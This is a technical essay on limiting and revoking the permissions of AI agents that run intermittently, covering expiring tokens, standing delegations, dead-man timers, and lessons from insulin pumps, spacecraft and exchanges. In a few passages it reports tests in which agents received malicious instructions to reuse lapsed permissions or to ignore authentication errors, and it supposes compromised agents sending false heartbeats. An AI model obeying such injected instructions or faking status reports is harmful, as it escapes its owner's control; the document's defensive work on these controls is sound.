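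The access could also do harm. In six further tests, a model used a permission legitimately and then received a malicious instruction to use it again after the subtask had closed. The tests covered file changes, changes to a repository's version-control data and network connections. The version that didn't withdraw permissions carried out all six forbidden actions, and PORTICO carried out none. Six staged cases can't show how often this would happen in practice.

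Withdrawing access reduced the number of tasks agents completed. In tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks under PORTICO and all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to restore it, and sometimes the model did not request a new grant.

The end of a session is a natural point to withdraw an intermittent agent's access, and the scheduler can report it without relying on the model. But a session that crashes may never send that signal, so its permissions still need a time limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other events that should end access: a cancelled workflow, a change of model or prompt, and tampering with the agent's memory. All of these can happen between sessions.

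Withdrawing a permission affects only requests that still require it. Zhu and Wang point out that a token may already have been used to create another token or to authorise a job that will not check it again. Similarly, the trading agent's buy order stays open at the exchange after the token expires.

### Shorter or longer than the gap

If an ordinary token expires before an intermittent agent's next session, the agent can't even cancel an old order. If the token lasts longer, it stays usable for hours while nobody is watching. The agent would use a 12-hour token for ten minutes, or 1.4% of its life, and for the rest of that time only someone else could use it. If one session failed to start, the token would also expire before the next. To allow for one missed session, the token would have to last more than 24 hours, which doubles the number of orders a thief could place.

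Much of the advice on agent security favours short-lived permissions. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, recommends tokens that last less than an hour over a system for revoking them, and suggests lifetimes of a few minutes for short-lived sub-agents. This works if the agent can get another token when it needs one, but an agent that starts at 3 a.m. has no user present to log in for it.

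*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, considers an agent that spends days or weeks setting up accounts and equipment for a new employee. It argues that short-lived tokens tied to a user's login are incompatible with such work, and that the agent needs a lasting identity of its own. It also warns that anyone who steals this identity could act across several company systems for a long time. In practice, long-lived tokens have led to breaches, and expired credentials have led to outages.

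Asking a person to approve each new session would avoid the lasting credential, but the agent would have to wait until someone was awake. The approval might also be a weak check. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. If the credential were tied to a heartbeat instead, an agent that is normally silent would lose it in every gap between sessions.

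### Standing delegation

A standing delegation separates the lasting grant from the permission to act. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) includes one in AgentBound, a design for controlling agents that run periodically. The owner signs a document that identifies the agent and sets the most it may ever do, how often it runs and a final expiry date. At the start of each session, AgentBound uses this document to issue a short-lived permission, called a task delegation.

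When a session is due, AgentBound checks that the standing delegation is still valid and fetches the owner's current rules. It then issues a task delegation with its own identifier, a narrower set of permitted actions, a short expiry time and a reference to the exact version of the rules. If the owner lowers a spending limit between sessions, the new limit applies from the next session without anyone updating the agent. If the owner cancels the standing delegation, the next session gets no permission. AgentBound never issues a token for a missed session, so no unused permission remains from it.

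*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, applies the same idea to an agent that compares financial records every night. The owner approves a template for the task once. Each night, the scheduler triggers a new credential that covers only the listed records and actions and lasts at most ten minutes. The software that runs the agent holds a secret key that the model never sees. The credential works only with that key, so a stolen copy is useless on its own.

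The trading agent could have a 30-day standing delegation and, at the start of each session, receive a token that allows 20 orders and expires after 15 minutes. Over 60 sessions, these tokens would allow at most 1,200 orders, compared with about 2.6 million for a 30-day token. For most of each gap between sessions, no token could be used to place an order.

A thief who steals only the standing delegation can't use it to place an order at the exchange. They must first present it to the issuing service to get a token, and the service should also require proof of the agent's identity, such as a signature made with the agent's private key. If the service accepts the delegation alone, the thief can get a working token at any time until the owner cancels the delegation or it expires, which makes the delegation almost as dangerous as the long-lived token it replaced.

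A thief who also has the agent's key can pass for the agent. The maximum permissions and the final expiry date still apply, and the schedule can limit the damage further if the issuing service enforces it. If the service issues only one token per scheduled session, the thief can't get one between sessions. If the thief takes the next session's token first, the real agent's request fails, which signals a problem to the owner. With a stolen 30-day token, the owner would see no sign of the theft until the orders appeared.

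In the worst case, someone steals the keys that the owner or the issuing service uses to sign permissions and can then create new permissions. Kaul and colleagues assume that these keys are safe. The design therefore concentrates the risk in a few keys that the owner can keep away from the agent. This is an improvement only if the owner protects those keys better than the agent's tokens. Kaul and colleagues have published a plan for testing AgentBound but no results so far.

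### Rights that should not lapse

If the issuing service is down when the trading agent wakes, the agent gets no token. The system has failed closed, which also blocks emergency sales. Some rights should therefore remain available after the others expire.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and leases for all others. More powerful permissions have shorter maximum leases. In their example, permission to read lasts up to 60 minutes and permission to write up to 20. The issuer ends each lease whether or not the agent cooperates. The proposal is untested. They note that it limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it can do, since a secret can leak in seconds.

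The trading agent's baseline could include reading the account and selling what it already holds, but not buying, borrowing or moving money out. The right to sell would cover at most the 1,000 units held. A thief could still sell them at a bad moment, and the owner has to weigh that risk against being unable to sell in a crisis. The exchange would have to recognise this restricted permission, or the owner would have to keep a separate program running to check the orders. That program must not depend on the issuing service, or it would fail whenever the service did.

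Permission to cancel orders is harder to classify. Cancelling the buy order reduces the account's risk, but cancelling the stop order removes the account's protection. Both are the same operation at the exchange, so a rule based on the type of operation, like Parkinson and colleagues' division into reading and writing, can't distinguish them. The lasting permission should cover cancelling buy orders only, and cancelling a stop order should require a current session token.

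The orders need different lifetimes for the same reason. The buy order should expire no later than the start of the next session, while the stop order should outlast at least one missed session. If both orders expired with the token used to place them, this would prevent the unwanted purchase but leave the 1,000 units unprotected.

Emergency rights are also easy to remove by mistake. Parkinson and colleagues suggest reviewing the baseline and proposing to remove permissions the agent has not used for some time, but a right to sell in a crisis may go unused for years. Silverlock warns that an unused permission may exist for a rare recovery. In both proposals, a person makes the final decision. The owner should mark such rights as exempt from removal and test them regularly, for example by selling a single unit while the issuing service is switched off.

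## Theory: dead-man mechanisms for an agent that is normally silent

Expiring permissions don't cancel orders an agent has already placed or alert the owner when the agent fails to return. A dead-man mechanism can do both. An early version was a locomotive switch that the driver had to hold down, so the train stopped if the driver collapsed. Exchange timers that cancel open orders and command-loss timers on spacecraft follow the same principle. In all of these, silence is a sign of trouble, but the trading agent is normally silent for 11 hours and 50 minutes of every 12 hours.

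### What silence can reveal

In ordinary software, a program called a *failure detector* waits for regular messages, or heartbeats, from another program, usually every few seconds. If none arrives within a set time (the *timeout*), the detector suspects a crash. It can't be certain, because a slow program or a delayed message looks the same from outside. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) considers this problem in systems with no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation may take. In such a system, any timeout, however long, can run out while the program is still working.

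A failure detector can be described by two properties. *Completeness* means that it eventually suspects every program that crashes. *Accuracy* limits how often it suspects programs that are still running. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that always suspects every program is complete and one that never suspects any makes no false suspicions. Practical detectors have to compromise, commonly by lengthening the timeout after each false suspicion, which makes further ones rarer but slows detection.

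The right timeout also depends on what happens when a program is suspected of having failed. In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, a mistaken suspicion can delay the work but can't corrupt the result, so timeouts can be close to the typical delay. Isis, a toolkit for building distributed programs, forced any suspected program to shut down, even a healthy one, so it needed timeouts closer to the worst-case delay. For the trading agent, an email to the owner can go out early, but an instruction to sell the holding should wait for stronger evidence.

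### Watching for a missed appointment

Standard heartbeat monitoring doesn't suit an agent that is off most of the time. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin et al., 2026) proposes a common format in which AI agents report their state to a server. An agent must send a heartbeat at least every 300 seconds, and the server marks it as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without one. The trading agent would therefore be marked unreachable 12.5 minutes after every session. It could instead send the protocol's sign-off message, which marks the silence as planned, but the server would then stop monitoring it and would not notice if it never came back. For agents that exist only while handling a request, the paper recommends that a long-running component, such as the software that starts them, report on their behalf. This keeps the record current but doesn't show that the next session will happen.

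The owner can instead require the agent to check in by a set time and have the mechanism act if it doesn't. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, explain why the deadline should depend on the schedule rather than on when the last check-in arrived. A common type of detector restarts its timer at each check-in, so an early check-in brings the next deadline forward and a late one delays it. Their alternative sets each deadline a fixed time after the check-in is due. With sessions at midnight and noon and an allowance of 30 minutes, the deadlines are 00:30 and 12:30. If the clocks agree, this detector catches any crash within 12.5 hours, however long earlier check-ins took to arrive.

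For an intermittent agent, a timer that restarts at each check-in can reveal a failed session hours later than a fixed deadline would. Suppose the owner starts an extra session at 08:00 to ask a question. A 12.5-hour timer would restart and run until 20:30, so nobody would find out before then if the noon session failed. A fixed deadline would reveal the failure at 12:30. An agent that starts only when an email arrives has no scheduled session to miss, but its owner can add a short daily session just for checking in.

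Chen and colleagues also distinguish how often a detector makes mistakes from how long each mistake lasts. Two detectors can both be right 75% of the time while one makes four times as many mistakes, each a quarter as long. Short mistakes may do no harm on a status display, but the number of mistakes matters more for a mechanism that sells assets, because each one can trigger a sale.

### How many missed sessions to allow

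A session can fail for a reason that soon passes, such as a network error. If the mechanism then acts although the agent would have returned at the next appointment, the alarm is false. Let p be the probability that a session fails, N the number of sessions a year, and m the number of consecutive misses after which the mechanism acts. If failures are independent, the chance that m particular sessions all fail is p^m, so

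false alarms per year ≈ N · p^m.

The agent runs every 12 hours, or 730 times a year. The table below shows the owner's choices at a 2% failure rate, leaving out the 30-minute allowance. The last column assumes the price can fall by at most $0.25 an hour.

| Missed sessions before acting | False alarms a year | Delay since the last session | Largest fall in price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | About 15 | 12 hours | $3 |
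| Two | About 0.3 | 24 hours | $6 |
| Three | About 0.006 | 36 hours | $9 |

Each additional miss required before acting cuts false alarms by a factor of 50 and delays action by 12 hours. Acting after one miss produces a false alarm about every 25 days, and acting after three produces one roughly every 170 years. But a steady price fall could use up the agent's $4 margin above the stop order in as little as 16 hours, so only the one-miss rule is sure to act before the price reaches the stop order.

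If the scheduler retried a failed session after one hour and again after two, three failures in a row would still occur only about 0.006 times a year, and the mechanism could act after 14 hours instead of 36. This works only if the three attempts fail independently.

### When sessions fail together

On 10 April 2024, ChatGPT had a major outage from 17:56 to 20:56. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI took 2.7 hours to identify the cause and about ten minutes to put a fix in place. A program that called the service at 18:00, 19:00 and 20:00 could have failed all three times for the same reason.

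Disruptions of this length are common. *AIDA*, a registry of AI service failures (Wu, 2026), lists 303 disruptions at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI that lasted between one hour and 24 hours, from January 2025 to October 2026. They averaged 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 hours at OpenAI, and at each company they added up to between 5% and 6% of the period. Many disruptions affect only some requests. In Chu and colleagues' older data, all 25 outages of Anthropic's API were partial. A 2% failure rate is therefore a reasonable assumption for a single session. The length of the disruptions is a bigger problem for hourly retries than for sessions 12 hours apart, because several retries can fall within one disruption.

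Rare long outages still matter, because the three-miss rule gets its very low false-alarm rate from multiplying small probabilities. If one outage a year covered three consecutive sessions, the rate would rise from the table's 0.006 to about one a year. Regular patterns have a milder effect. Chu and colleagues found that failures at OpenAI and Anthropic followed strong weekly and monthly cycles. In the extreme case, if all of the agent's failures fell on the same day of the week, each session on that day would have a 14% chance of failing. The yearly average would still be 2%, but two misses in a row would happen about once a year instead of 0.3 times.

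A single failure can also disable both the agent and the mechanism. Failures at cloud providers accounted for 27% of the disruptions for which Wu found a stated cause, although most status reports gave no cause. The mechanism should therefore run on a different cloud provider from the agent, or at the exchange, and it should not need a language model.

When a model provider has a disruption, an agent that needs the model can be unable to trade while other traders' programs continue. Wu compared activity on the Ethereum blockchain during AI disruptions with activity at other times. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. Programs already running were unaffected. Arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets, continued at 99% of their usual rate during disruptions.

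If someone runs 100 such agents on one model, an outage can trigger all of their dead-man mechanisms together, and a rule to sell would put 100 holdings on the market at once. Before acting, a mechanism could send a small test request to the model provider to check whether a wider outage has stopped the agent. The result helps the owner decide what to repair, but it doesn't make the holding any safer, because the price can fall just as far during an outage as after a single agent crashes.

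### What a check-in proves

A session can start on time, check in and then fail before it does anything useful, for example because the exchange rejects its orders. Gosmar and colleagues point out a similar problem with continuously running agents, which can keep sending heartbeats from one part of the program while the main part is stuck. They recommend sending heartbeats from the main part and including a counter that goes up with each completed step. If the counter stops for too long during a task, the server marks the agent as stalled. The counter measures activity, so an agent that repeats the same useless step would still increase it. A compromised agent could also send valid heartbeats with false reports indefinitely.

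The trading agent's check-in should therefore depend on the state of the account. At the end of a session, an ordinary program could get the holding and open orders from the exchange, and send the check-in only if a stop order covers every unit. A session that left 500 units unprotected would count as missed. Each extra condition can cause false alarms, for example when the exchange replies slowly, so the program should check only what must hold until the next session.

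### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, builds a dead-man mechanism into the credentials themselves. The design is for a parent agent that starts many child agents. If the owner shuts down the parent, the children can normally continue until their tokens expire, often an hour later. Under Deochake's scheme a child's credential works only together with a recent signal from its parent:

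1. The parent derives a key for the child from its own keys and issues a credential tied to the public key that services use to check the parent's heartbeats.
2. At regular intervals of length Δh, the parent signs a heartbeat that contains the number of the current interval, and sends it to its children.
3. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat and returns the result with its credential.
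4. The service uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is no older than a limit, Wmax. It then checks the parent's signature, the tie between parent and child, and the child's signature.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do all this without contacting anyone. When the parent stops, its last heartbeat ages and the children lose access. The time W during which they can still act is limited to

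W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε,

where ε is the largest clock error. The term Δh appears because a heartbeat carries only the number of its interval and not an exact time. At the suggested setting of Δh = 10 seconds and Wmax = 30 seconds, a service accepts heartbeats from the current interval and the three before it. If the parent stops just after an interval begins, its last heartbeat remains valid for the rest of that interval and three more, which makes 40 seconds. A clock error of one second extends this to 41.

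Deochake tested the scheme on a hierarchy of 49 agents in four levels, with settings that gave a limit of 20 seconds. After the agent at the top stopped, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds. In another test, an agent received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It kept trying, but the services refused all ten attempts. The paper also reports a 90-fold improvement over ordinary tokens, which is just one hour divided by 40 seconds. Very short-lived tokens could achieve a similar limit wherever agents can reach the issuer to renew them. The scheme's more distinctive advantage is that services can enforce the limit while cut off from the network.

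This advantage disappears if someone steals the parent's signing key. The thief can produce new heartbeats indefinitely, and services can't distinguish them from real ones. The owner then has to tell every service to reject the key, which requires a working connection. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware so that even an attacker who controls the agent's software can't copy it.

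Lost heartbeats also lock out healthy agents. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. When each agent relayed heartbeats to three others, the rate was 10.8% no matter how few messages the network lost, because no path led to about a tenth of the agents. Sending more heartbeats would not have helped those agents, just as retries do not help during an outage.

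An intermittent parent stops sending heartbeats whenever its session ends, and its children lose access within 40 seconds. This is useful if the children should stop when the parent does, but it also disables any program meant to manage orders during the gap. The parent could sign heartbeats in advance (4,320 for a 12-hour gap), but together these would amount to a token valid for 12 hours. Deochake advises limiting the supply of pre-signed heartbeats to a small multiple of Wmax.

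For longer gaps, an always-on component has to send the signal. It could sign heartbeats until 12:30 and then stop if the trading agent has not checked in, so that every dependent credential fails within another 40 seconds. Because this component holds the signing key, it needs better protection than the agent. Stopping the heartbeats also can't cancel an order that is already open.

### Choosing what to do when the deadline passes

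A dead-man mechanism can cancel orders, freeze the account, reduce the holding, hand control to someone else, or send an alert. Suppose it acts when the price is $49, before either of the trading agent's orders has taken effect. The losses below include paper losses on units the agent still holds.

| Action at $49 | Price slides to $41 | Price jumps from $47 to $41 | Same jump, then a fall to $35 |
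|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeze new orders, or only send an alert | $7,500 | $12,500 | $15,500 |
| Cancel both orders | $9,000 | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| Cancel only the buy order | $4,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Cancel the buy order, sell 500 units and reduce the stop order to 500 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Cancelling every order removes the stop order and leaves 1,000 units unprotected, even though having nothing pending sounds safe. If the price falls gradually, the loss is more than twice what it would be if the mechanism had cancelled only the buy order. If the price drops straight to $41, the loss at that price is $9,000 either way. With the stop order in place, the position is then closed. Without it, the units can lose more or recover. A return to $50 would erase the loss on them, but until then nobody is managing the risk.

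To cancel selectively, the mechanism must be able to distinguish protective orders from others. A rule that cancels every buy order works for this account, but in an account that had sold borrowed assets, it could cancel the order that limits the loss. The agent can avoid this problem by labelling each order when it places it, and a separate program can check the labels against the holding before the session ends.

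A freeze on new orders stops a thief or a malfunctioning agent from placing any, but leaves the buy order open. In the table it does no better than an alert. Reducing the holding gives the smallest losses but costs the most after a false alarm, because the owner gives up half of any recovery or pays to buy the units back. Handing over control suits situations that need judgement, provided the person or backup program has current information, permission to trade and enough time. An alert costs almost nothing but doesn't help if the owner is asleep.

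How long the mechanism should wait depends on these costs. Suppose the agent really fails to return once a year, and each 12 hours of waiting then costs $500 on average. If the mechanism only cancels the buy order, a false alarm might cost $20, and acting after one miss costs about $790 a year, compared with about $1,010 after two. If it sells the whole holding and a false alarm costs $200, the yearly total is about $3,420 when it acts after one miss, $1,060 after two and $1,500 after three. With these invented but plausible numbers, the mechanism should cancel the buy order after one miss and sell only after two. It could alert the owner and cancel the order at 12:30, then sell at 00:30 if the agent also misses its midnight check-in.

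When the mechanism acts, it should also raise the session number that the exchange or order-checking program requires, so that orders from an overdue session fail.

### Failing closed or failing open

Deochake argues that an agent unable to prove its authority should have none, because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm. A mechanism that fails closed also doesn't need to diagnose the fault, which can't be done from silence alone. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, gives some support for strong stopping mechanisms, noting that nothing stopped the system in four of five documented harms.

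The same article also gives a reason not to halt everything. It proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to keep essential services going when an AI system is interrupted. They would only have to provide a defined minimum, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Deochake accepts that freezing healthy agents after 40 seconds would be unacceptable for critical work, and offers a grace period that extends the limit. Thirty extra intervals of ten seconds would raise it to 340 seconds. A broken connection would then have five more minutes to recover, but a rogue agent could also keep acting during that time.

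Faults in the mechanism itself complicate the choice. If it loses its connection, it stops receiving check-ins and may sell even though the agent is healthy. Before any drastic step, it should confirm that it can reach both the exchange and the service that records check-ins. If the mechanism crashes, nothing happens when the agent disappears. A second program can detect a crash with ordinary heartbeats, since the mechanism, unlike the agent, should never be silent.

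The trading agent doesn't have to fail entirely open or entirely closed, because its buy order can lapse while its stop order stays in place. Other commitments are harder to divide. If an agent rents machines that run a customer's website, shutting them down limits the owner's bill but cuts off the customer, while leaving them on keeps the website running but lets the bill grow. The owner has to decide in advance which machines provide the minimum service, how long to pay for them while the agent is silent, and who takes over when that money runs out.

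## Field experience: insulin pumps, spacecraft and exchanges

For decades, some machines have had to keep working when their controllers stop sending commands. An insulin pump keeps delivering insulin when the program that adjusts it crashes, a spacecraft keeps flying for days or weeks between commands from Earth, and an exchange keeps orders open after a trader's computer loses its connection. Engineers in each field have had to decide which instructions stay in force, which lapse and what a timer should do.

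### Insulin commands that expire

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). An insulin pump supplies it as a slow background flow, the *basal rate*, which the patient programs on medical advice. The pump also gives single larger doses called *boluses*, usually at meals. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness, and too little for too long causes a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

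OpenAPS, an open-source project, publishes a reference design for a program that runs on a separate small computer and adjusts an insulin pump. Every five minutes the program reads a glucose sensor, checks what the pump has recently delivered and decides whether to change the flow. It makes the change with a temporary basal rate, normally set for 30 minutes. If the program then stops for any reason, the pump itself ends the temporary rate when the time runs out and goes back to its programmed rate.

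The program first predicts where glucose will settle:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × active insulin).

Suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and one unit is still active in the body. OpenAPS predicts that glucose will fall to 130, so reaching a target of 100 takes another 0.6 units. If the pump's normal rate is 1.0 unit an hour, OpenAPS raises it to 2.2 units an hour for 30 minutes. If OpenAPS crashes immediately afterwards, the pump still delivers the intended correction and no more. OpenAPS chooses every command so that the patient is likely to stay in a safe range even if no other command follows.

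The original algorithm, oref0, can't give boluses. A fault that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount, whereas repeating a temporary rate only extends it slightly. The program also limits the rate to the lowest of the pump's own maximum, three times the highest programmed rate of the day, and four times the current programmed rate. If these came to 5, 3.6 and 4 units an hour, the limit would be 3.6. A wrong command at that rate would deliver 1.3 units more than the programmed rate before it expired, lowering glucose by about 65 mg/dL. The limit is meant to keep such an error small enough for the patient to correct by eating something sugary.

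Temporary rates still usually expire after 30 minutes. According to LoopKit's documentation for Loop, a similar open-source system, a temporary rate runs for at most 30 minutes if the program lacks the data for a new prediction. Leibrand (2025), a co-founder of OpenAPS, gives the same duration for Medtronic pumps. Pumps can allow much longer, with one user guide on ManualsOnline giving a range from 30 minutes to 24 hours, so the short expiry is the software designers' choice. It is six times the interval between calculations, which leaves time for a brief loss of contact. The same multiple of the trading agent's interval would be three days, which is far too long for a buy order because much more can go wrong in a market in three days than in a patient in half an hour.

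### When the programmed rate is unsafe

Falling back to the pump's programmed rate works badly when the patient's glucose is already low. OpenAPS then sets the insulin flow to zero for 30 minutes and renews the command until glucose starts to rise. If the program stops before then, the zero rate expires and the pump resumes its programmed rate, although the patient's glucose may still be low and the patient may be asleep. The programmed rate can also be too high after hard exercise, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin, or too low during an illness.

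Keeping the pump's insulin rate at zero for longer would protect the patient that night, but leaving it there indefinitely would deprive them of insulin. No single rate is safe in every state and for any length of time, so a controller can't be assumed to fail safely just because it stops everything.

A later algorithm, oref1, sets the length of the zero rate according to the risk. After meals it gives small boluses, which act faster than a temporary rate but can't be withdrawn once delivered. Before each bolus, it calculates how long the pump would have to deliver no insulin for glucose to return to a safe range if the body absorbed no more of the meal. It sets a zero rate of that length, confirms that the pump is running it, and only then gives the bolus. If contact then fails, the zero rate is already running and will last as long as the predicted danger.

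The trading agent could use the same sequence. Where an exchange allows linked orders, the agent can attach a stop order to its buy order, so that each new unit is protected as soon as the purchase goes through. This avoids leaving 500 units unprotected, as in the earlier example, without placing a stop order for units the agent doesn't yet own.

Oref1 also guards against acting on stale information. It checks the pump's reservoir and dosing history, calculates the bolus, then checks the reservoir again just before delivering the bolus. A change in the reservoir would mean that the pump had delivered some insulin since the calculation. Two computers controlling one pump could still pass these checks at almost the same moment, so oref1 limits each bolus to one third of the insulin the patient needs. Two boluses at once would deliver at most two thirds. An agent whose sessions might overlap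 could limit the size of its orders in the same way.

### Evidence from patients

The project reports millions of hours of use by thousands of people and says oref1 has been at least as safe as oref0 in avoiding low glucose. These are its designers' own assessments, and users who build such a system themselves are unlikely to be typical patients.

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence. Burnside and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 97 children and adults to either an open-source system using the OpenAPS algorithm or a pump and sensor without automatic control. After 24 weeks, the share of time in the target glucose range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% in the automatic group and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other. No one in either group had severe low glucose or acid build-up. Two people using the automatic system withdrew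 because of connection problems.

The trial supports the system as a whole, including whatever interruptions occurred in daily use. It did not compare different expiry times or include deliberate shutdowns of the program, so it can't show how much of the safety came from expiring commands. With 97 people, it could also have missed rare failures.

### Spacecraft that act on silence from Earth

On a space mission, the ground team is the intermittent controller. It sends commands during scheduled contacts, and the spacecraft follows stored instructions in between. In 2023, Voyager 2 was about 20 billion kilometres away and a radio signal took more than 18 hours to reach it, so the spacecraft had to deal with urgent faults by itself.

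Many spacecraft carry a *command-loss timer*, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it runs out, the onboard computer works through stored responses, such as switching to another receiver or antenna, in case an onboard fault is blocking commands. The more general response to a fault is *safe mode*, in which the spacecraft stops its observations, keeps essential equipment powered and warm, points itself to generate power or communicate, and waits for instructions.

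In April 1978, Voyager 2's timer ran out because the ground team had sent no command for a week. The main receiver was working, but the computer switched to the backup, which turned out to have a shorted capacitor. The backup could no longer follow the small changes in radio frequency caused by the motion of the Earth and the spacecraft, so it missed the team's signals. After 12 hours without a command, the computer switched back to the main receiver, which failed permanently about half an hour later.

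The team then could not reach Voyager 2 until the timer ran out again a week later and reconnected the damaged backup. Engineers worked out the narrow band of frequencies that the receiver could still detect and adjusted their transmissions to match. Voyager 2 went on to visit Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune.

The first switch was a false alarm, because the receiver still worked and the ground had simply stopped sending commands. The main receiver might have failed anyway, and a week later the same timer saved the mission by reconnecting the backup. The timer worked in both cases because it responded only to missing commands, whatever the reason. The episode also exposed a fault in a backup that had seemed ready for use. An owner who relies on a second cloud provider or a rarely used emergency credential could discover a similar fault at an equally bad time.

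Afterwards the team prepared for a complete loss of contact. Green's *Backup Mission Load* describes a stored plan that would let Voyager 2 make a minimum set of observations and send them to Earth if it could no longer receive commands. After the Jupiter encounter in 1979, a new version covered Saturn as well as Uranus, which the spacecraft would not reach until 1986. The plan could be designed to work for years without a controller because engineers can predict the positions of planets that far ahead, whereas a trading plan that old would be worthless.

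### Regular resets and unfamiliar fallbacks

A scheduled reset can repair a mistake that cuts off the controller. On 21 July 2023, the ground team lost contact with Voyager 2 after sending commands that turned its antenna slightly away from Earth. Universe Today's *Oops. NASA Accidentally Points Voyager 2's Antenna Away from Earth* reports that the team expected an automatic reset to reorient the spacecraft and restore contact. The reset was due in mid-October, about 12 weeks after the error. In early August, controllers picked up the spacecraft's carrier signal and got a correcting command through, so they didn't need the reset.

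The equivalent for an AI agent would be a job outside its control that restores a known-good schedule and permissions every week. If the agent disabled its own wake-up by mistake, it would be off for at most a week. The reset would also erase useful changes, so it should cover only the settings the agent needs to start again.

Other fault responses on the Voyagers have protected the spacecraft but interrupted their work. In January 2020, Voyager 2 missed a planned manoeuvre, which left two high-power systems running together, and its fault protection turned off the science instruments. According to NASA JPL's *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations*, engineers turned off one of the two systems, turned the instruments back on, and reviewed the rest of the spacecraft before collecting data again. Voyager 2's power supply loses about four watts a year, so an overlap that was harmless early in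 the mission can now exceed the available power. Owners of long-running agents face the same kind of slow change if the price of a rented service rises while the spending cap stays the same.

In October 2024, Voyager 1 appeared to stop transmitting. The flight team suspected that fault protection had switched off the usual transmitter and turned on another, which the spacecraft had not used since 1981. The second transmitter's signal was much fainter, and NASA reports that engineers were not sure they could detect it, but they found it. They then tested the link instead of immediately restoring the usual transmitter, because they did not yet know what had triggered the fault protection. Similarly, an agent that finds its account frozen should not lift the freeze before it knows what caused it.

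### Planned silence and status beacons

NASA's New Horizons spacecraft, which flew past Pluto in 2015, spent 1,873 days of its journey there in hibernation, in 18 periods of 36 to 202 days. Most of its systems were off during these periods, but its flight computer kept checking the spacecraft's condition and sent a simple radio tone to Earth about once a week so that the ground team could tell planned silence from trouble. One "green" tone meant everything was normal, and seven "red" tones indicated different problems. The team could detect a tone without receiving a full stream of data, which saved time on large antennas.

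A missing tone was also informative because the team knew when to expect one. This is the fixed-deadline check from the theory of failure detectors, but the tone also indicated the spacecraft's state during the gap. For the trading agent, the program that checks the stop order at the end of a session could also run during the gap and send the owner a daily "green" message while the language model stays off.

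The mission's engineers also changed how the spacecraft responded to faults when a pause would lose valuable observing time. Normally, it entered safe mode, stopped work and contacted Earth. During the closest approach to Pluto, that pause could have ruined observations that nobody could repeat, so for the days around the flyby, engineers set the spacecraft to deal with a fault and rejoin its planned sequence.

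### Orders that outlast a connection

Exchanges let traders choose how long an order stays in force. A *good-till-cancelled* order remains open until it executes or someone cancels it, although some exchanges set a maximum life. A *good-till-date* order expires on a chosen date. Cboe's *Cancellation of Carried Orders or Quotes Between Sessions* describes a holiday schedule on which these orders carry over from one trading period to the next through a system restart, during which the exchange accepts no cancellations.

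*Cancel-on-disconnect* removes a trader's orders when their connection fails. CME Group, which operates several large US futures markets, explains how it detects a failure in *Cancel on Disconnect*. If a trader's system sends nothing for longer than its chosen heartbeat interval, the exchange sends a test message. If another interval passes without a reply, the exchange closes the connection and cancels the trader's resting orders. With a 30-second interval, this takes about a minute.

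The function leaves good-till-cancelled and good-till-date orders open, and does nothing after a proper logout. If the trading agent used it, logging out at the end of a normal session would leave both its orders in place. If the agent crashed during a session, the function would cancel an order valid only for that day but leave a good-till-cancelled buy order open. It would therefore give partial protection during the ten-minute session and none between sessions.

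Automatic cancellation after a disconnection can fail even during a session. Some market phases don't allow cancellations, so the function runs without removing any orders. An order may also execute before the cancellation reaches it. In that case, CME Group returns the message "Too Late to Cancel", meaning that the order has passed its commit point. CME advises customers to check their orders after an unexpected disconnection.

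Other exchanges have different rules. *Cancel on Disconnect*, from TMX, the operator of the Toronto Stock Exchange, describes an optional function that leaves the same two long-lasting kinds of order in place and also blocks new orders from the affected connection. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* describes a setting that lets traders on its futures exchange choose whether long-lasting orders are cancelled too. Deribit's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a gateway where each order must be tagged individually to be cancelled on disconnect, so any order an agent forgets to tag will stay open.

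Ending a session normally can cancel orders. The triggers for Coinbase's *private/enable_cancel_on_disconnect* include a properly closed network connection and ten minutes of inactivity. An agent that enabled this function and then closed its connection could cancel the stop order it had just placed to cover the time when it would not be running.

### Countdown timers and protective orders

A countdown timer cancels orders unless the trader keeps postponing the deadline. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, recommends a 60-second timer renewed every 15 to 30 seconds. At 15-second intervals, three renewals in a row can fail without triggering a cancellation. If the timer runs out, the exchange cancels every order in the account and disables the timer until the trader sets it again. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* gives the same 60-second timeout, renewed every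 15 seconds.

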